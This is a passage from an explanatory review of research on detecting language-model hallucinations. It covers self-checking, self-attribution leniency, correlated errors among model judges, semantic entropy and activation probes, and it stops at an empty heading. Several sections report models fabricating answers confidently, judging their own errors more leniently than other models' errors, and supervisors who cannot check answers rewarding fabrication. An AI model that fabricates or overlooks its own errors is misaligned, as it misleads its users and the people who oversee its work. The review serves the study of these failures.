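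The models were small and open, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but a larger Gemma model was no less certain of its errors than a smaller one. Instruction training seemed to make models more certain of their errors. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

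Something about particular questions seems to make a model confidently wrong. If these errors were random noise, they should fall on different questions in each setting. Of the questions in one trivia set that Mistral got wrong with high certainty in at least one setting, it did so in both settings for 28%, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors.

We can't infer from the 10% to 40% how common such errors are, because the experiment included only questions the model could answer and prompts the researchers chose to cause mistakes. Simhi and colleagues also based their measures on probabilities and repeated answers, rather than asking the models to flag their errors. But the results do show that a model can make a confident error even when it knows the answer. Asking the plain question again in a new conversation might catch such an error, since the model answered it correctly before.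 Having the model reread its answer in the original conversation could be less effective if the same context still influences it.

That remedy would not work for Ben's birthday, because the model has learned the wrong date. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out such false beliefs. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* examines a likely source of them: misleading patterns in the training text, such as a link between a surname and a nationality. Models made these errors confidently, and the errors persisted in larger models and after training to refuse.

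### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

A model may also answer a question because it recognises the subject, even if it doesn't know the fact being asked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

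One group of features leads the model to say that it can't answer, and these features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name made them more active, and the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

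The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model's answer sound uncertain.

This mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers' co-authors and a less familiar name.

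The Karpathy error was a reasonable guess, because the paper is about his field. But the model had no reliable sign that it was guessing, because recognising his name had weakened the response that normally stops it from guessing. The same mechanism might help explain why false associations are more common for popular subjects, and why models invent papers by well-known authors.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they often had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, and that activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments are good evidence that this mechanism contributed to the Karpathy error, but they don't measure what share of hallucinations it causes. They also concern the initial decision to answer,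 and a model could still flag the title when rereading it.

### Two worlds and one question

Mason and Anand argue that the problem is more fundamental than any particular mechanism, and support this with two impossibility theorems. Suppose someone asks, "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists, and abstain if neither the study nor the researcher exists. A model given only the question receives the same words in both cases.

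In this definition, a model is honest if it gives the appropriate response with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. To be honest in both worlds, it would have to report the conclusion and abstain, each with a probability above 50%. No model can do both, because the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

A self-check from memory has the same limitation. If the model gets the same question and writes the same answer in both worlds, its verdict on that answer will also be the same, apart from chance.

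This proof assumes the same model in both worlds, but what a model learns depends on the world it was trained in. If Dr Yamamoto had published the study, other papers might have cited it, and a model trained on those papers would respond differently from one trained without them. The theorem therefore applies only when training has left no useful trace of the difference. A model with search can also tell the two worlds apart by finding the study in world A and failing to find it in world B.

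Their other theorem covers models that can consult documents. A supervisor rewards or corrects the model during training but can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking an answer about Dr Yamamoto would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same unverified text in both worlds and gives the same feedback. Training therefore cannot make the model give that answer in world A and abstain in world B. Mason and Anand add that supervisors who cannot check an answer tend to prefer a plausible one to an abstention, which would push the model towards fabrication.

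Adding more judges doesn't help if each receives only the previous judge's output, because no judge can recover information that an earlier one did not pass on. Mason and Anand exclude systems in which a later judge goes back to the original answer or looks for other evidence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one answer that nobody can check to what a model can learn overall. A supervisor can check answers to many other questions, and a model may generalise from them. If training rewards it for abstaining on invented names that are easy to check, it may also abstain on the question about Dr Yamamoto. Claude probably learned its response to the name Michael Batkin in a similar way. Mason and Anand also restrict their argument to supervision after deployment, which fits poorly with a theorem about learning, and they accept that people preparing training data can spend much more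 time on each example.

A model's flags can be informative on average even if it can't tell which of the flagged claims are false, and neither theorem shows otherwise. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 200 about obscure people and 800 about familiar subjects. Half of the claims about obscure people are false, and the model can't tell which half. Of the claims about familiar subjects, 40 are false. If the model flags all 200 claims about obscure people and nothing else, it catches 100 of the 140 false claims (71% recall) and leaves 760 of the 860 true claims unflagged (88% specificity).

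Mason and Anand's own experiment also shows that text alone can carry some information about whether an answer is fabricated. Fabricated answers tended to be longer, and length detected them with an AUC of 0.63. Checking the 30% of responses that looked most suspicious by length raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%. Assuming every error found was corrected, those checks caught about half of the errors, while random checks of the same number of responses would catch about 30%.

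### A second signal after the answer

There is also direct evidence that a model's judgment of an answer can differ from the process that produced it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this difference to the one between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name, say the wrong one, and then recognise that it sounds wrong. A model produces an answer one token at a time, but can then process the question and the complete answer together.

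Researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer, without writing out any reasoning. The model was then shown each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and answered the question a second time. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so random sampling could not make the second answer differ from the first.

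Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. When it checked its answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. If we treat its rejections as flags for wrong answers, they had a specificity of 98% and a recall of 32%. From these figures, we calculate that it rejected about 9% of its answers, although 24.5% were wrong, and that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

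Among the wrong answers, the probabilities that produced an answer predicted whether the model would later reject it no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. The model's stated confidence was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.74. If the self-check relied only on the original probabilities, they should have predicted its verdicts. Stated confidence and the later verdict therefore seem to share information that those probabilities lack.

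Stated confidence is partly independent of the original probabilities, but it was no better at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUC of 0.74 against their 0.76. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a system relying only on those probabilities could not detect errors, because it had already chosen the most probable answer. This seems too strong, since the most probable date for Anna's birthday still has a probability of only 1/365, which is reason enough to flag it. A separate signal matters more for Ben's birthday, where the original probability is higher for the wrong date than for the right one.

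The researchers then looked for the signal in the model's internal activity at the line break immediately after the answer. At that point, the model has processed the question and the full answer, but not the instruction to check the answer, which comes later. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict, with an AUC of 0.986, whether Gemma would confirm or reject the answer. The best prediction from a combination of the model's visible behaviour, its original probabilities and the answer's correctness had an AUC of 0.908. The classifier predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong, so 0.986 doesn't measure how well the classifier detects falsehoods.

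To test whether the model uses this activity, they scrambled its internal representation of the answer while it was checking that answer. They measured the effect with d′, a score that is 0 when a model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. Scrambling reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at just the line break, in a layer about halfway through the network, raised d′ to 0.89, so that position carried enough information to restore most of the model's ability to detect errors.

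However, removing only the activity at the line break had almost no effect. The last token of the answer seems to carry much of the same information, and disrupting both positions did more damage in the middle layers than disrupting the last token alone. The main findings also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

These experiments are strong evidence that self-checking can add information, at least in two open models answering short questions. They are compatible with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, whose classifier uses only the model's probability of writing a statement. They also fit Mason and Anand's theorems, because the model may have relevant information for one question and none for another.

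Detecting an error was also easier than correcting it. When Gemma rejected one of its wrong answers, it nearly always gave a new one, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma's stated confidence was substantially higher for the errors it overlooked than for those it rejected. In its second answer, it changed only 27% of the overlooked errors, compared with 97% of the rejected ones. It was much better at rejecting wrong answers that another model had written for the test than at rejecting its own, especially if they were obviously unrelated to the question. This gives more reason to doubt that GPT-5.4's success with altered basketball scores would carry over to its own errors.

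## Whether models judge their own text more leniently

Gemma rejected wrong answers far more often when another model had written them. It may have lacked the knowledge to see the errors in its own answers, but a model might also judge a text more leniently because it appears to be its own. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have written the text.

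### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test with errors as simple as answering 3 when asked for 1 + 1. In one condition, Tsui inserted the wrong answer into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, the user's message contained the same wrong answer, and the model wrote a new reply. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, missing knowledge can't be the reason.

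Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. It was lower for two Claude models (41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but varied widely with the type of question.

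| Model | Questions | Corrected in user's message | Corrected in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | School maths | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |

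Part of the gap may have little to do with leniency. Nobody asked the models to check anything, and a model may stop after a reply that already contains an answer because it looks finished, whereas a user's message always needs a response. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, and limits the conclusions to the effect of position.

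Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On school maths, the open models corrected 18.3% of the errors in their own replies without "Wait" and 79.6% with it, compared with 88.1% of the errors in users' messages. The models could therefore make most of the missing corrections once something made them reconsider. But every answer in the test was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

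Models trained to reason before answering had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training text, which is full of words such as "wait" and "however" followed by a correction. Such words are rare in the examples that developers use to teach ordinary models to follow instructions.

Inserted errors help isolate the effect, but the model usually knows how to fix them. Tsui also took errors that small models had made themselves and moved them into a user's message. With the apparent author changed, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of its 130 factual errors, and Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of its 76. The two models may have been able to flag more, because a model can doubt a claim without knowing the right answer, as Gemma often did.

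### When someone asks for a verdict

Models may be lenient toward their own text even when explicitly asked to judge it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate identical work as more correct when its position in the conversation implies that they wrote it. A label naming them as the author has little effect by itself.

Labels seem to matter in some other tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received arguments against answers they had given. They changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when told that they had written the argument in an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models similarly committed to a moral position more often if the prompt called it their own past judgment. That effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. Both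 experiments involve arguments and opinions, so they are little help in estimating how often a label would make a model miss a factual error. Still, an evaluator who wants a model to flag false claims has no reason to tell the model that it wrote them.

### Accepting a correction

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for signs that models resist corrections to their own text, as they might if they judged it leniently, and found none.

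Researchers gave models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a requirement, the researchers prepared a small edit, and the program confirmed that it fixed the problem without breaking any other requirement. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation, without being told who had written the draft.

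In 85 comparisons across four model families, models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own text, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7. If anything, models accepted corrections to their own text slightly more often than other models did.

Some models are stricter than others, which weakens this comparison because the author and the other judge were different models. Authors rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits in every family, while the other judges rejected between 9% and 44%. The 44% comes from only 13 drafts, all by Llama 3.3 70B. Without those drafts, the overall difference shrinks to about −1 point by our calculation. That still shows no extra resistance from authors, but strict outside judges could have hidden a small amount. The experiment also used mid-level models, because stronger ones rarely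 fail such simple requirements, and it did not test factual corrections.

Accepting a correction is much easier than finding an error unaided. To find an error, a model has to start checking, work out which part is wrong and know enough to recognise the mistake. A proposed edit shows where the problem is and how to fix it. In this experiment, the conversation also contained the requirement, so the model didn't need to remember any facts.

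This difference could reconcile the results of Guey and Bougault with Tsui's. "Wait" removed most of the blind spot in Tsui's test even though it contains no information about the error, so the main obstacle there seems to be that models don't start checking. Asking a model whether to accept an edit also prompts it to check. The lenient ratings are harder to explain this way, because asking a model for a rating already asks it to check. Perhaps leniency matters more when a model forms an overall impression than when it considers a specific change. None of these experiments gave the same models the same errors in both tasks, so this remains a guess.

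For a model, flagging its own claims is more like rating its own text than accepting an edit to it, because the evaluator asks the model to check but can't point to the error. A model that readily accepts corrections may therefore still have low flag recall.

### Flags from a fresh conversation

The obvious remedy is to copy the text into a new conversation and ask for flags there, without saying who wrote it. Tsui's results support this, since models corrected far more errors when the text came from a user, but the evidence from longer texts is weaker.

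Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them. In a fresh conversation, the model found 27% of the errors, and 31.5% of the problems it reported were real. In the original conversation, it found 28% of the errors, but only 26% of the problems it reported were real. The difference in the score combining these two measures could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation did worse than the fresh one, finding 23% of the errors, with 21% of the reported problems being real.

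Song left out one of the three runs in the original conversation because the records might not be unedited model output. If that run had been included, reviewing in a fresh conversation would have been significantly better than a single review in the original one, so the case for a fresh conversation depends partly on whether those records are reliable. The errors were also planted, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes.

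*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on their own natural errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six, always in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the wrong answers written by others would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable ones of its own.

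Nothing in the conversation identified the author, so the models probably accepted these answers because they still judged them correct. Hiding the earlier answer and asking the question again did not help much, because the models repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases. Medical images are especially difficult, and five of the models accepted wrong answers much less often on general images. Still, the result shows that a fresh conversation can remove the signs of authorship without correcting the model's underlying errors.

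### Flags from another model

Another model might not share the beliefs of the model that wrote the text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models that solved problems and checked each other's answers. They calculated the gain from checking by subtracting the accuracy of all the solver's answers from the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

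The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked itself, somewhat larger when it checked a model from the same family, and largest across families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gains were higher for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual knowledge, so a second model helps least with the kind of claim that models most often fabricate. A checker can test a Sudoku solution against the rules even if it can't solve the puzzle, but it can't check a birthday without the correct date.

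The second model also has to be good enough at finding errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the texts with 150 planted errors to models from other companies to review. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

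An evaluator who moves the flagging to a fresh conversation or another model also has to measure recall and specificity again.

### Errors that models share

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

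For example, suppose a second model answers the same questions, and we flag every answer on which the two disagree. Suppose also that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The two then agree on 30% of the first model's errors, so flag recall is 70%. If they gave the same answer only a third of the time when both were wrong, recall would be 83%.

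Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A strong second model may therefore be a more knowledgeable but less independent evaluator.

The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

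Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

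Some of these shared errors may reflect debatable questions, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and they had disagreed on many items. The same doubt applies to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). It found signs that GPT and Claude models confidently share wrong answers to difficult science questions, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. On one question, all four models chose D but the answer key had B, which could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key.

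Choosing judges from different model families reduces the problem somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. A panel can still be useful when its judges' errors are correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers by the same model. On all seven sets of problems, agreement among several different models worked better than a single model's verdict. On one mathematics competition, it raised the share of correct choices from 30.0% to 56.7%.

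How much a second model helps depends on why the first one was wrong. If neither model has learned Anna's birthday, they will probably give different dates, which shows that at least one is wrong. But if both have learned to give the birthday of Ben, who is more famous, as Anna's, they will agree on the wrong date, and neither will flag the other's answer.

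## Signals that do not rely on the model's stated verdict

Guessing often leaves traces even when a model doesn't flag the guess. If we ask for Anna's birthday ten times, a model that hasn't learned it will probably give ten different dates. When it writes one of them, its probabilities are spread over many others, and its internal activity may differ from when it recalls a fact. Researchers have built detectors that use each of these signs and don't rely on the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true.

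### Agreement among repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a method that needs only the model's text. The model writes its main answer, then answers the same prompt another 20 times with random sampling, so that the answers can vary. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 other answers supports each sentence of the main answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. A sentence's score is the average of its 20 values, so a score near 1 means that almost none of the other answers support it.

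The test used 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, in which annotators found 73% of the sentences at least partly false. The method detected false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. But flagging every sentence would give a precision of 73%, so the result is weak evidence of the method's precision on text with few errors.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduce disagreement to a single number for each question:

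1. The model answers the question ten times with random sampling.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "10 September" and "She was born on September 10th" count as one.
3. The evaluator calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The result is zero when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. This version is for models that return only text. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can use them to weight the answers.

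Suppose we ask for the birthdays of Anna, Ben and Clara from the earlier examples, and of David, whose birthday the model knows well.

| Person | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Clara | The true date five times, and five different wrong dates | 1.50 |
| Ben | One wrong date nine times, another date once | 0.33 |
| David | The true date nine times, another date once | 0.33 |

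A semantic entropy threshold of 1 would flag Anna and Clara. The flag on Anna is almost certainly right. The flag on Clara is a false alarm if the model's final answer is the true date, because semantic entropy is measured for the question and is the same whichever date the model gives. SelfCheckGPT scores each statement instead, so with these ten answers as the comparison, it would give Clara's true date a score of 0.5 and any wrong date at least 0.9. Neither method can distinguish Ben from David.

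Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.70 for a method based on the model's own judgment of its answer. The models date from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters. The self-judgment method seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in newer models.

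Grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put the two kinds of answer in different groups, so it wrongly predicted a confabulation.

For longer texts, the method breaks the answer into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the claim's score is the average entropy of the answers across its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

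### Token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so even a single answer can show uncertainty. Mason and Anand measure this with the entropy at each position t:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. If a whole date were one token, the entropy at that point would be 5.90 for Anna and 0.91 for Ben. Averaging the entropy over the answer can hide a high value like Anna's. In a ten-token sentence where the model is certain of every token except her date, the average is only 0.59, so some methods use the highest value instead.

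On the same 200 questions used to test stated confidence, per-token entropy had an AUC of 0.757 with the four small models' results pooled. According to the paper's description of the analysis, this AUC measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones, so it is not directly comparable with the AUC of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence.

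The test with a limited number of checks is more useful. Checking 30% of responses, chosen by entropy, raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, while choosing them by length raised it to 87.6%. Entropy's advantage over length was between 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points when 10%, 20% or 30% of responses were checked.

Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations, with lower entropy for fabricated citations than for real ones. They suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible author and year, while a real citation requires specific details. An evaluator who flagged high entropy would then flag real citations more often than invented ones. They give no separate AUC for citations, and they are inconsistent about the usual direction, showing high entropy for plausible inventions in one illustration but reporting lower entropy for fabricated responses in the overall results. Looking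 up cited sources and using entropy for everything else raised accuracy to 91.8% at the 30% budget, but did slightly worse than entropy alone at 10%.

A model trained to say "I don't know" may do so with very low entropy, which makes the abstention look like a confidently stated fact. An evaluator should therefore count abstentions separately before applying the entropy signal.

Training can also make the probabilities less informative. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. After instruction training, many models put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice option, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. Of the four confidence measures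 tested on long answers, only agreement among the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated, meaning that answers with, say, 80% agreement were right about 80% of the time.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can train a classifier to recognise errors. The training data consist of the model's answers, labelled right or wrong, and a record of the network's activity as it produced them. The classifier learns which patterns of activity go with errors, then estimates the probability that each new answer or token is wrong.

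The simplest kind is a linear probe. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For each token, the probe calculates

probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers describing the activity at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

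The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling process found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as hallucinated. It also labelled a detail as hallucinated if the search found too little information to decide. The probe therefore learned to predict which details Claude could not confirm, including some that are true but obscure.

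*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a detector that uses more of the network's activity. It takes as input the final layer's activity at every token and the attention maps from all layers, which record how much each token draws on the others. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so a long answer takes hardly longer to check than a short one. Two small networks summarise the compressed data, and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

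The researchers trained a separate Gnosis for each model on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, and created the labels by comparing the model's answers with known ones. They then tested it on new questions of both kinds and on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions not used in training.

| Model | AUC, competition maths | AUC, trivia | AUC, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
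| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Gnosis did worse on the unfamiliar questions. For the Qwen models, its AUC advantage over token entropy also shrank, from 0.15 to 0.23 on trivia to only 0.04 to 0.08 on MMLU-Pro. For gpt-oss-20B, the advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.14. Gnosis usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. Exceptions included gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers, where Gemini had an AUC of 0.92.

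A version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7B model also worked on larger models in the same family. Its AUC was 0.93 on mathematics answers by the 4B Thinking model, close to the 0.96 of the version trained on that model. Ghasemabadi and Niu caution that Gnosis transfers less well between models that write in different styles, and that it is not a universal judge.

Gnosis has no independent source of facts about the world, so it can only detect errors that leave a recognisable pattern. Cheang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why such detectors do poorly on false associations. They argue that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true.

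### The same false answer every time

Ben's wrong birthday appeared in nine of ten answers, but some errors appear in every sampled answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. The paper tests how well several signals separate these errors from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

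| Signal | AUC, inconsistent errors | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgment of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Activation classifier, familiar question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Activation classifier, unfamiliar question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The drops for token probability and activation classifiers are more informative because the definition does not require them. The model's own judgment beat semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight comparisons, so a model's flags can catch some errors that agreement between its answers misses, even if agreement is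 the better signal overall.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten sampled answers were identical for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one question set. Semantic entropy can therefore catch at most about 88% of the hallucinations on that set, unless the evaluator also flags unanimous answers. The paper proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain.

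This problem may be worse in larger models. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but the highest recall possible from checking agreement falls from 75% to 50%.

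A second model can help detect these errors. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through another model, trained a classifier on that model's activity, and combined its score with the original classifier's. On familiar question sets, this raised the AUC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

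Other researchers look for different signs in the same model. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses gradients, which measure how a model's calculations respond to tiny changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) changes parts of the question and measures whether each change makes the model favour its answer more or less. This could reveal when an answer depends on a misleading association, such as between Obama and Chicago, but according to the paper, arithmetic errors may not work this way.

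### Errors inside long answers

Testing these signals on individual claims is difficult because the labels may be wrong, as some were in Obeso and colleagues' study. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with only one correct long answer, which a program can calculate. For example, models multiply matrices or replace every letter in a DNA sequence with the letter it pairs with. The program grades each number or letter by exact match.

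In tests of more than 50 models, scores based on token probabilities worked better than stated confidence. But within a single answer, these scores often failed to pick out the wrong items, and for many models the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.7. When items from all answers were pooled, the scores ranked whole lines, such as matrix rows, significantly better than single items. Pooling makes the task easier because a signal can do well just by separating easy answers from difficult ones.

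Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but reduced the AUC by 23.3% on average, which would turn an AUC of 0.80 into 0.61. One likely reason is that the researchers measured confidence only in the final answer. By then, a model may largely be copying a result from its reasoning, so the final tokens are highly probable even if the result is wrong.

Errors also led to more errors. Once 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. The grading exaggerates this in some tasks, because a model that skips one DNA letter shifts all the later ones out of position. But the model also made more errors after the researchers replaced correct letters in its unfinished answer with wrong ones, which doesn't shift the later letters.

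In factual text, one invented claim can make the next look certain. Suppose a model guesses that Anna's birthday is 14 March and adds that she is a Pisces. The star sign follows from the date, so the model gives it a high probability even though it is probably false. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found this pattern in long answers by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim (10,900 claims) than for the first false claim in a run (2,858 claims).

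A threshold that catches the first error may therefore miss most of the errors after it. These misses affect a per-claim rate more than a per-response rate, because one flag is enough to mark the whole response. However, the comparison covers only false claims. If true claims later in an answer also have lower entropy, a different threshold could still separate true claims from false ones.

### Turning a score into a count

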